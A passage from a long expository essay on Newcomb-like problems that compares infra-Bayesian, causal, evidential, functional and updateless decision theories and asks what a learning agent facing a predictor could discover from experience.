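The agent takes one box. The combination that tempts a CDT agent, taking both boxes when the opaque one is full, occurs only in a contradictory state and never contributes to the worst case.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, which uses a similar device called the "Nirvana trick", objected that this is just EDT in disguise. An EDT agent that was certain the predictor couldn't be wrong would make the same choice. The reply accepted this for Newcomb's problem but not for other cases. XOR blackmail is one where the two come apart. With a 1% chance of termites, and with $1 million as a loss of 1, the calculation gives:

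| Agent's policy | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay when it receives the letter, whereas an EDT agent pays. The infra-Bayesian agent compares policies before it knows whether a letter will come, and its update preserves that comparison. It pays in counterfactual mugging for the same reason.

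Newcomb's problem itself does not require this machinery. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* points out that the hypothesis is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box leads to a full box and taking both leads to an empty one. AIXI could find that environment too. Both AIXI and an infra-Bayesian agent learn to one-box only if they start with such a hypothesis. If the infra-Bayesian agent does, and it achieves low regret, meaning that it earns nearly as much as the best policy would, it must converge to one-boxing.

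### Pseudocausality

Even an agent with the right hypothesis fails against some predictors. In one version of transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing it full. The following table compares what each policy actually earns with what the infra-Bayesian model guarantees it.

| If the box is empty | If the box is full | Real payoff | Guaranteed by the model |
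|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $0 | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

For the first two policies, a correct prediction would fill the box. But the adversary can choose the false prediction that the agent would take both boxes if the million were there, which leaves the box empty. The agent then can't show that the prediction was wrong. The model guarantees the agent $1,000 if it takes both boxes when the million is missing, whatever it would do if the million were there.

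*Pseudocausality* excludes such cases. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy A with the following property. If another policy B acts as A would in every situation that can occur when an agent follows B, then B is also optimal.

The transparent version above fails this test. An agent that always takes both boxes never sees the million. One optimal policy also takes both boxes when the million is missing, and differs only in what it does when the million is there. So the two-boxer does what that policy would do in every situation it meets, but earns a thousandth as much.

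A small change makes the problem pseudocausal. Suppose the predictor instead leaves the box empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes when it sees that the box is empty. The best policy is to take only that box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full, which earns $1,001,000. An agent with the wrong policy finds the box empty and takes both, so it now encounters the situation on which the prediction depends.

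*Formalizing Newcombian problems* states a theorem that if a problem is pseudocausal, the best result in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the best result in the real problem as the agent gives more weight to the future, and policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are optimal for the problem. The theorem covers what an agent should do once it has the model, but it doesn't cover how many rounds the agent needs to learn that the model is true.

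Noise in the predictor can also help, by making it easier to learn about than a perfect predictor. Suppose that when the predictor in the first transparent version expects the agent to take both boxes, it fills the box by mistake with probability 0.01. An agent that takes one box whenever it sees the million will then occasionally contradict a false prediction. If the adversary makes the false prediction in every round, there is only a 0.7% chance that 500 rounds will pass without a contradiction. Over enough rounds, taking one box when the box is full becomes the best policy in the model as well.

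One person who discussed this failure with Kosoy expected a learning agent to do better. Kosoy replied that there is probably an impossibility theorem behind it. A learner that observes something a hypothesis rules out has to drop that hypothesis and act on the others. If an agent intends to take both boxes, its hypothesis about the perfect predictor implies that it will never see a full box. If it sees one anyway, it will drop the hypothesis and have no remaining reason to leave the $1,000.

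Kosoy also thinks an agent following her later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, would one-box in a repeated version of this problem. But the theory might fail in another case she gives, where the agent presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. The agent may treat the version of itself that pressed the other button as someone else, whose behaviour it can't predict, and take both boxes.

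### An agent that was given the answer

Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes. The program stores the corners of each set of distributions, because the worst case always occurs at a corner. In each round it checks a list of candidate policies, including random ones, picks the one with the best worst case, and draws an action from it.

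In their version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are 10 and 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average reward is then 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11), which rises with p when α is above 0.55.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 6 |
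| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 1 |

In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the simulated agent consistently chose the better policy and earned the corresponding reward. The same approach found the best policies, some of which require randomising, in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there was, in their words, "nothing to be learned". Worst-case evaluation makes no difference either, because an agent that knows its environment exactly has only one distribution in its set. Any program that calculated each policy's expected reward from the same formula would have made the same choices.

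Aryal and colleagues claim in their abstract that their agent outperforms classical decision theory agents in Newcomb's problem, but their simulation of the problem included no CDT or EDT agent. They argue that a CDT agent would take both boxes, and that an EDT agent would take one box without understanding the causal structure. They credit their own agent with making the right choice for the right reason. The simulation can't support that comparison with EDT, because an EDT agent would behave the same way.

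The agent did learn in another experiment, which had no predictor. One of two slot machines paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of costing the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learned the payout rates in the ordinary way but did not assign a probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that assigned one.

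| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in this table always chose the machine that looked best. The infra-Bayesian agent was more cautious, which protected it from a disastrous prior, but it did much worse than the Bayesian agent when the world was nearly always safe. In a comparable test for Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to learn whether the box's contents depend on its policy. Nobody seems to have run such a test with an infra-Bayesian agent.

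### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Kosoy and Abram Demski discussed the theory's guarantees at length in the comments on Finnveden's post. Both think decision theory shouldn't separate choosing an act from learning a model. Demski doubted that learning alone would produce the right behaviour against a predictor much weaker than the agent.

In his test case, known as "agent simulates predictor", the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's program and find out what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Whatever it finds, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But the predictor can predict this reasoning without simulating the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that predictably took only the opaque box would get $1 million.

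Demski worried that a learner might settle on two-boxing here, or never settle. While it takes both boxes, a model in which one-boxing brings the million looks attractive. When it takes one box, it has reason to favor a model in which its choice doesn't influence the predictor, because two-boxing pays more in that model.

Kosoy's answer depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can easily model it, because the predictor is much simpler than the agent. The agent will learn that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box, and will converge to one-boxing. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, the agent will converge to two-boxing.

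She wasn't convinced that the second kind of problem is a fair test. She had once joked about a "predictor" that was a single line of code that always defects, with a comment explaining that it defects because it knows the other player will. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak for an agent to care about, and was willing to drop the purely logical versions of the problem as requirements.

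### Impatience and the first round

Demski then supposed that encounters with the predictor are far apart and that the agent discounts the future steeply. In that case, the $1,000 it can have now may outweigh everything it would gain later from a reputation for one-boxing.

How steep the discounting has to be depends on how quickly the predictor learns. Suppose it fills the box only after the agent has taken one box 100 times in a row, and keeps filling it as long as the agent one-boxes. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per round gives up about $63,000 in present value during the first 100 rounds and gains about $36.6 million afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives up about $10,000 and gains about $265.

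Kosoy thinks the impatient agent should take both boxes, because it prefers a small gain now to a larger one later. If it could make a commitment that the predictor would see, it would take both boxes now and commit to one-boxing next time.

Demski didn't accept that the agent's values explain the result. He asked her to imagine that the agent and the predictor both think for a while before the first round, and that the predictor is likely to be right even then. An agent disposed to one-box would find $1 million in the first round, so even someone who cared only about that round would be better off with that disposition. A similar difficulty arises if the agent knows which round is the last. It has no future rewards to protect in that round, so it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, which can remove the reason to one-box in the round before, and so on back through the earlier rounds.

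Kosoy replied by asking how the agent knows that the predictor will be right in the first round. It would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, but then it would again learn a model in which one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. She also saw a tension in assuming that the predictor is reliable when the agent has far more computing power, since the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it.

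They came closer to agreeing on the case he had originally described. Demski agreed that a sufficiently impatient agent does best by taking both boxes if the predictor's first guess is fixed and only later guesses are good. Kosoy is mainly interested in agents that discount the future very little, because an agent that starts out ignorant and discounts steeply has no time to learn. They still disagreed about whether an agent that takes both boxes, and can see that it would have been richer as a one-boxer, has made a mistake that a theory of learning should correct.

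### Deciding early

Demski proposed a way for the agent to earn the million in the first round. Deliberation takes time, and even a slow predictor can follow the first steps of a fast agent's reasoning. If the agent decided to one-box early on, before working out what the predictor would do, the predictor could foresee that choice and the agent would get the million.

The agent would have to know that deciding early is a good idea. Demski suggested that it spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller, randomly chosen problems of the same kind. It would try only to maximise its score on each one, but it could still notice that early decisions do better when something is trying to predict it. It might notice too late, and then its best option would probably be to take both boxes.

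Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and described how an infra-Bayesian agent might learn it over repeated rounds. In her version, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and random numbers at the start of each round and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that takes too much compute for the predictor to simulate. In that case, the predictor might, for example, assume the worst and leave the box empty. The agent can then learn the hypothesis that the box will be full if it runs no such programs and takes one box. Under this hypothesis, that policy guarantees the million, so the agent converges to avoiding the compute-heavy calculation and taking one box.

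The agent could also learn exactly how the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's internal state. That hypothesis doesn't specify what state the agent will be in, so it still guarantees only the poor payoff. Kosoy's solution requires hypotheses in which running a program has side effects in the outside world. Ordinary models of learning agents leave out such hypotheses because in those models thinking happens outside the environment.

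Kosoy suggested letting agents make binding commitments to handle counterfactual mugging. Demski objected that an agent might make a foolish commitment before it knew enough, and suffer for it forever. Kosoy replied that commitments should expire after a finite time. Demski hoped for a theory without an arbitrary time limit, and suggested judging a system of commitments by whether it helps the agent achieve low regret.

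### Predictors that respond to probabilities

Kosoy and Demski agree that a perfect predictor causes no problem for learning, because its prediction matches the action in every round. Demski accepts that a learner will then one-box no matter how steeply it discounts the future, even if it has no way to commit itself.

Kosoy thinks the problem is harder when the predictor responds to the probability of a choice. The contents of the box then depend partly on what the agent might have done but didn't. She compares this with counterfactual mugging, where the agent's payoff also depends on a situation that didn't arise. An agent would find it hard to discover such a dependence from experience. She thinks an infra-Bayesian hypothesis could express it but would be fairly complex and difficult to learn.

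*Formalizing Newcombian problems* doesn't cover this case, because its predictors forecast deterministic policies. Aryal and colleagues cover it, but they supply the formula.

Some of the difficulty is the number of rounds needed. Every round tests the rule if the prediction matches the action, but if the prediction responds to the agent's probability of choosing an action, the agent has to hold its policy fixed and estimate how often the box is full. Estimating this to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 400 rounds, and the agent then has to repeat the process at other probabilities. Ten policies would take about 4,000 rounds, many of them spent on policies that earn little. The agent would also have to record the probability it used in each round.

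## What a learned link between action and prediction means

Armstrong thought that a CDT agent would do better against a predictor if it adopted an inaccurate model in which its decision causes the prediction. An agent that has learned such a model takes one box and finds the million every round, which raises the question of whether the model is really wrong. Some philosophers say that the arrow from action to prediction is correct. Others would keep the arrow but start it at an earlier decision, a computation or the agent's decision theory.

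### Causation from the agent's standpoint

*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) defends the arrow by comparing causation with chance. David Lewis held that guiding rational belief is part of what makes something a chance. If someone knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and knows nothing else about how it will land, she should be 50% confident that it will land heads. Price thinks causal beliefs guide an agent in a similar way, by fixing how confident it should be of each outcome given each act. These are the probabilities that EDT uses. On this view, if the million tends to appear when the agent takes one box, then taking one box counts as a cause of the million, and CDT recommends it too.

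Price argues for this with a betting game. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. The coin is fair, but a reliable informant who knows the future says that whenever the agent bets, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. By the coin's chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. By the informant's figure, they are worth $1 and $49.50. Lewis thought that someone with such information should follow it and ignore the chances, so the agent should bet on tails.

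If the agent has a third option, not betting, the informant's figure holds only on condition that the agent bets. Lewis's version of CDT ignores evidence from the agent's own acts, so it puts the odds at 50–50 and recommends heads. But no sensible agent would refuse a free bet, so adding that option shouldn't change which bet is better. Price concludes that Lewis let evidence overrule chance but not causation, and had no good reason to treat them differently.

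One could say that causation works strangely in Newcomb's problem, so that CDT recommends taking one box. Or one could keep the ordinary notion of causation and say that rational choice does not follow it in these rare cases. Price thinks taking one box is rational either way. He adds that his view agrees with CDT in more realistic cases, such as those where a gene causes both a habit and a disease.

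Price expects his critics to call this a verbal trick, since relabelling the link between act and prediction can't make an irrational act rational. A two-boxer could accept his use of the word "cause" and still point out that the money is already either in the box or not. An agent that has tossed a coin the predictor can't foresee has a further reason for doubt, because it knows that the forecasts correlate with its deliberate choices but not with the coin's. Price could restrict the arrow to deliberate choices, since the probabilities he has in mind are those of an agent that is deciding. The arrow would then not show what would happen if something other than deliberation determined the action, which people normally expect a causal claim to do.

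### A decision made before the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box, without asking them to change their view of causation. According to Neal, Spohn holds that the agent has in effect decided before the predictor examines it, even if it has never considered the question. Later deliberation only uncovers a view the agent already held. The decision therefore comes before the prediction and causes it, so causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

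Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion, and that Newcomb's problem gives them plenty of time to do so after the boxes are filled. This objection is good if the predictor is only moderately accurate, but weaker if it is nearly perfect. If the forecast depends only on the agent's earlier view, a change of mind in front of the boxes normally makes the forecast wrong, so with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, such changes can happen in only about 1% of rounds. An agent that sees the forecast match its action in 990 of 1,000 rounds has good evidence that its second thoughts rarely change what it does, or that the predictor foresees them too.

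A more serious difficulty is that the decision Spohn describes is already in the past when the agent faces the boxes. To evaluate do(decision = one box), the agent has to imagine having held a different view before the predictor examined it. A two-boxer can agree that this view would have been good to have but deny that the agent can still adopt it in time. The difficulty is milder for an agent that plays many rounds, because the conclusion it reaches in one round is the view the predictor will find in the next.

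### A node for the decision procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares, and later Levinstein and Soares, trace both the action and the prediction to the output of one computation, the agent's decision procedure. The graph used in their functional decision theory (FDT) must therefore include a node for that procedure.

MacDermott and colleagues make this more precise with a mechanised causal graph. Each ordinary variable gets a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of the agent's action is its decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor adjusts its prediction to how the agent decides. In this graph, CDT still intervenes on the action and EDT still conditions on it. FDT intervenes on the decision rule, which changes both the action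 and the prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues also distinguish theories in which the agent chooses an action based on what it has observed from theories in which it chooses a whole decision rule without using those observations. They call the second kind *updateless*. Combining this distinction with the three ways of calculating gives six theories. In transparent Newcomb, the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box.

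| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT that updates on observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

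Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. It uses only ordinary physical causation, from the agent's decision rule to the predictor. So an agent can take one box by choosing its rule instead of its action, and it doesn't need a theory of computation to do so.

The prisoner's dilemma is the only problem in the table where the kind of causation matters for an updateless theory that intervenes. Both twins run policies compiled from the same source code. If changing the agent's policy means changing only what this one copy compiled into, the twin's policy stays the same, and the agent should defect. If it means changing how the code compiles everywhere, the twin's policy changes too, and the agent should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of change an intervention on a *logical* variable.

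They also state the best objection to it, which is that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what a logical intervention does. If an experimenter edited the source code before copying it, both twins would change, but ordinary causation already explains that. Editing one copy afterwards would change only that twin. Neither experiment shows what would happen if the same code had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a substitute, because an agent can learn from observation alone which decision rules go with which payoffs. It makes the same choices as FDT in all three problems in the table. They think the two theories differ only in problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion.

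### No arrow from the act

Sjölander considers an arrow from the act to the prediction logically impossible, because the prediction comes first. His graph has an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction instead.

Sjölander first proves that if agents' models are correct and their decision theory affects their payoffs only through their acts, a population that follows CDT does at least as well on average as one that follows EDT. A population does best under what he calls personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises its own payoff rather than the average payoff of people in its situation. Newcomb's predictor breaks the second assumption because it responds to how agents decide as well as to what they do. Agents who follow personal decision theory also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they do no better than agents who follow CDT.

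Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction. CDT agents always collect x but miss z more often, so on average they are x − zΔ better off than EDT agents. The threshold for Δ is therefore x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes.

Suppose the predictor expects half of all agents to take two boxes when everyone follows EDT. EDT agents then average $500,000. If the proportion rises to 50.05% when everyone follows CDT, Δ is 0.0005, and CDT agents average $1,000 + $499,500 = $500,500, which is $500 more than EDT agents. If it rises to 51%, Δ is 0.01, and CDT agents average $1,000 + $490,000 = $491,000, which is $9,000 less than EDT agents.

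The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine Δ. Suppose age and education largely determine which decision theory people follow, and the predictor looks only at age and education. Its forecasts could match people's choices 99% of the time, which is more than enough for EDT to recommend one box. But if a policy-maker taught everyone EDT, the forecasts wouldn't change, and each person who switched from two boxes to one would lose $1,000.

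Measuring Δ would require assigning decision theories to agents at random and checking whether the forecasts change. Very few agents are needed if Δ is close to 1. Distinguishing a Δ of 0.001 from zero would take about two million agents in each group, if roughly half of the forecasts are for two boxes.

A two-boxer can accept all of this. Sjölander compares theories by what happens when everyone has to follow them, while the two-boxer defends a single act by someone whose decision theory the predictor has already examined. The comparison matters more to an agent that can still change how it decides.

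### When the agent may be the simulation

Neal thinks that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, and that the answer depends on how the predictor works. An agent following CDT takes both boxes if the predictor sorts people into categories but, he argues, only one if the predictor is nearly perfect.

Neal first considers what near-perfect prediction would require. A predictor could try to improve its accuracy by using more details about each person, down to the strengths of individual synapses, but then no earlier participant would resemble the present one closely enough for past records to help. A person's choice might also depend on whether she recalls a certain memory, or whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal concludes that to be right 99.99% of the time, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail.

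Neal then assumes *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends only on how a system works, whatever it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious and has the same kinds of thoughts as the person. So a participant deciding what to do can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Neal assumes that she gives each possibility a probability of one half, and that she wants the real participant to get the money even if she is the simulation.

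| The participant is | Effect of her taking one box instead of both |
|---|---|
| the real person | the real person gets $1,000 less |
| the simulation | the real person gets $1,000,000 more |

Under CDT, the expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, because only what this one participant causes counts. Under EDT, what her choice indicates about her counterpart also counts, and the gain is $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. Taking one box is the better choice under both theories. The causation is ordinary, since the simulated choice determines what the predictor later puts in the box.

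The participant should take one box unless she is almost certain that functionalism is false. Neal accepts that if a simulation were a "zombie", which behaves like a person without being conscious, she would know that she wasn't the simulation. He thinks she should then treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and take both boxes. But even a small chance that she is the simulation is enough to justify taking one box. If w is her probability of being the simulation, she gains by taking one box when $1,000,000w exceeds $1,000(1 − w), which happens when w is above about 0.001. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance that a simulation would be conscious, and splits that evenly between being the simulation and being the real person, then w is 0.005 and taking one box is still worth $4,005 more.

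Even given that certainty, an accurate zombie would reason as the person does, including the step "I am conscious, so I must be the real one". It would then take both boxes, so the predictor would leave the opaque box empty.

The argument depends more heavily on two other assumptions. One is that the simulation cares about the real participant. If it cared only about itself, its choice would make no difference to it, because it presumably ceases to exist soon afterwards. The participant should then decide as if she were real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference may be incoherent, since a person changes from minute to minute and still cares about her future self. The other assumption is that the participant knows how the predictor works, or can infer it because nothing else would explain the predictor's accuracy. A learning agent's record of matches shows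 how accurate the predictor is, but not how it works.

Neal also doubts that anyone could simulate a person perfectly, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly. A digital agent is much easier to copy. If its surroundings are digital too, a predictor could run a duplicate on a faster computer and get a perfect forecast. Neal doesn't apply his conclusion to that case, because he isn't sure whether two identical runs of a program would produce two conscious beings or one.

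Some would object that a participant who may be a simulation isn't facing Newcomb's problem, because she can't be sure that the boxes are already full. Neal accepts this as one way to read the rules, and says that on this reading Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor is impossible.

If the predictor runs several imperfect simulations, the participant may do best to randomise. Neal considers a predictor that runs three and goes with the majority. If each version of the participant takes both boxes with probability t, the predictor expects both boxes with probability 3t² − 2t³. Sjölander gives a general rule for such cases: at the best random policy, the rate at which the probability of a two-box prediction rises with t equals the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Here that means 6t(1 − t) = 0.001, so t is about 0.00017. The average payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents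 more than from always taking one box. Neal thinks even this trivial gain refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always make the same choice.

### Why Neal takes both boxes from a weaker predictor

When the predictor uses categories, nobody simulates the participant, so she knows she is real. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. The predictor correctly predicts the choices of 80% of them, perhaps using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. A participant doesn't know which differences matter or how they affect people's choices. But under any particular causal story, she would be $1,000 better off taking both boxes, so Neal thinks she should take both even without knowing which story is true. He suspects that people who take one box here do so because the causes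 are too complicated to picture.

The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument about a case with a single cause. Suppose one gene inclines people towards one-boxing or two-boxing, the predictor bases its prediction on that gene, and a participant can take a test to learn which variant she has. Pollock says that she should take both boxes whatever the test shows, so she should take both without testing first.

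Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that the test changes the problem. Her choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test, because afterwards she already knows. He sees nothing inconsistent in taking one box before the test and both after it. But EDT does have an uncomfortable consequence. If the variants are equally common and the predictor is right 80% of the time, an EDT agent would refuse the test even if it were free, because it expects $800,000 from taking one box now and only $501,000 from taking the test and then both boxes.

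### Does certainty change anything?

Neal doesn't consider perfect predictors, because he doesn't see how one could exist in the real world or how a participant could be absolutely certain of having met one. But people sometimes feel that a perfect predictor would make the problem fundamentally different. If the predictor can't be wrong, two of the four outcomes in the payoff table can't occur, and the dominance argument depends on outcomes that the agent is sure it will never see.

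Neither theory's calculation changes abruptly when the predictor becomes perfect. Under EDT, raising the accuracy from 99% to 100% adds $10,000 to the value of taking one box and subtracts $10,000 from the value of taking both. Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at either accuracy. Someone who takes both boxes from a predictor that errs once in a trillion rounds, but one box from a predictor that never errs, is basing the choice on a difference no one could ever notice. The dispute doesn't require certainty, since Ahmed himself uses a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

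A learning agent can't become certain that the prediction will match its action. If it starts out treating every level of accuracy as equally likely and then sees n matches in a row, it assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to a mismatch in the next round. After 1,000 matches, that probability is still about 0.1%.

### Laws of nature as perfect predictors

Certainty does matter in an argument by Ahmed and Adam Elga, which Fusco sets out and tries to answer in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then together with the state of the world in the distant past they imply everything an agent will do, and in that sense the laws are a predictor that never fails.

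The agent is highly confident in a deterministic theory of physics. It faces two separate bets, and in each it can raise its hand or keep it down.

- First bet: raising the hand wins a prize if the theory is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if the theory is false.
- Second bet: the agent gets $1 million if the distant past was such that, according to the theory, it would raise its hand. It gets an extra $1,000 for keeping its hand down.

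Raising the hand seems right in the first bet. The second bet is a Newcomb problem because the agent can't affect the distant past, so a CDT agent should keep the hand down.

Suppose the agent is 99% confident in the theory whichever act it considers. If it supposes that it raises its hand, it should be at least 99% confident that the past was of the kind that pays the million. If it supposes that it keeps its hand down, it should be at most 1% confident of this. Raising the hand is therefore worth at least $990,000 in the second bet, and keeping it down is worth at most $11,000. So the agent raises its hand, which is equivalent to taking one box. To avoid this, it would have to hold the past fixed and suppose that the theory is false if it does something other than what the theory implies. But then it loses its reason to raise its hand in the first bet.

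Elga proves that no set of probabilities supports both of the choices a causal decision theorist wants. The proof assumes that the agent gives zero probability to breaking the laws of nature, even when it supposes that it acts differently. For example, the agent must give zero probability to a case in which the theory of those laws is true, the theory and the past imply that it raises its hand, and it keeps its hand down.

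An intervention in a causal graph violates this assumption. The intervention do(hand down) sets the hand's position without changing the past or whether the theory is true, so it includes the case that Elga excludes. A CDT agent that calculates this way can make both choices, but it has to base its decision partly on something it is certain can't happen.

Fusco answers the argument differently, using Skyrms's account of deliberation, in which an agent's changing inclinations are evidence about the prediction. In her example, someone who lives in Hoboken is 75% confident that she will stay there tonight and that a very good predictor expects her to. The predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go there. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so she becomes more inclined to stay. In a second problem, the predictor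 has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going always gets her $5 more than staying, so she sets off, and on the way she becomes convinced that the predictor expected her to go.

She begins both problems with the same beliefs and ends them with different ones. Fusco argues that the agent in Elga's two bets can do the same. Elga's proof shows that one set of probabilities can't support both choices at the moment of acting, but the agent can have a different set in each bet by then. If she faces both bets at once, their payoffs add up to a new problem that is usually not a Newcomb problem, so CDT doesn't necessarily recommend keeping the hand down.

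This change in beliefs can't save CDT by itself. Let h be the agent's final probability that the past was of the kind that pays the million. Suppose the agent keeps h the same for both acts, as CDT requires, and never considers breaking the laws. Then the theory has probability at most h of being true when the agent supposes that it raises its hand, and at least h of being false when it supposes that it keeps its hand down. Raising the hand therefore never looks better in the first bet, whatever the value of h. A causal decision theorist has to reject Elga's assumption as well.

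A learning agent could not use an experiment to break the link between its action and the laws, as it could with any other predictor. If the world is deterministic, the laws determine how every coin lands, so the link would hold even if the agent tossed a coin to choose its action. This seldom matters in practice. The relevant facts about the distant past are far too detailed for the agent to know, and it could learn whether they implied a raised hand only by watching its own hand. The link would affect its winnings only if someone offered a bet like the second one.

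### What a learner's data could decide

Some of these disagreements are about how a particular predictor works, and evidence could settle them.

| What the learner finds | What this counts against |
|---|---|
| Forecasts don't match a coin the predictor can't foresee | An arrow from the physical act to the prediction |
| Forecasts often fail when agents change their minds in front of the boxes | Spohn's claim that they had already decided |
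| Forecasts stay the same when someone assigns decision rules at random | An arrow from the decision rule to this predictor |
| The predictor uses only records such as age and education | Neal's reason for taking one box |

Other disagreements would remain however much evidence the learner collected. If the learner found that the predictor runs a copy of its program, it would still not know whether the copy is conscious. The physical and logical readings of twins' shared code both imply that the twins always choose alike, so observing their choices can't decide between the readings. Price and Lewis could agree on every frequency in the record and still disagree about whether to call the link causal.

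Evidence may also change a CDT agent's beliefs without changing its bets. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, argues that this could happen in real experiments with entangled particles. According to Bell's theorem, measurements on such particles can be correlated in ways that no common cause in their past could explain, if influences can't travel faster than light. CDT calculates an agent's chances by averaging over causal hypotheses, and it ignores any correlation between those hypotheses and the agent's act. Cavalcanti claims that a CDT agent that gives any credence to certain causal accounts of quantum theory would therefore have to bet against quantum theory's predictions in some games, no matter how often it had seen them come true. He concludes that either CDT is wrong or rational agents should bet differently depending on which causal account they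 believe, even when the accounts predict the same results.

The same thing happens with a predictor that reads the agent's decision rule and is right 99% of the time. Suppose outsiders run two experiments that the predictor can't foresee. In the first, they assign actions at random after the prediction, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. In the second, they assign decision rules at random before the prediction, and the rule of taking one box pays $979,000 more on average. Both results are consistent with CDT, Spohn's theory and FDT. Under CDT, the agent should choose based on the first result, while under Spohn's theory and FDT, it should choose based on the second.
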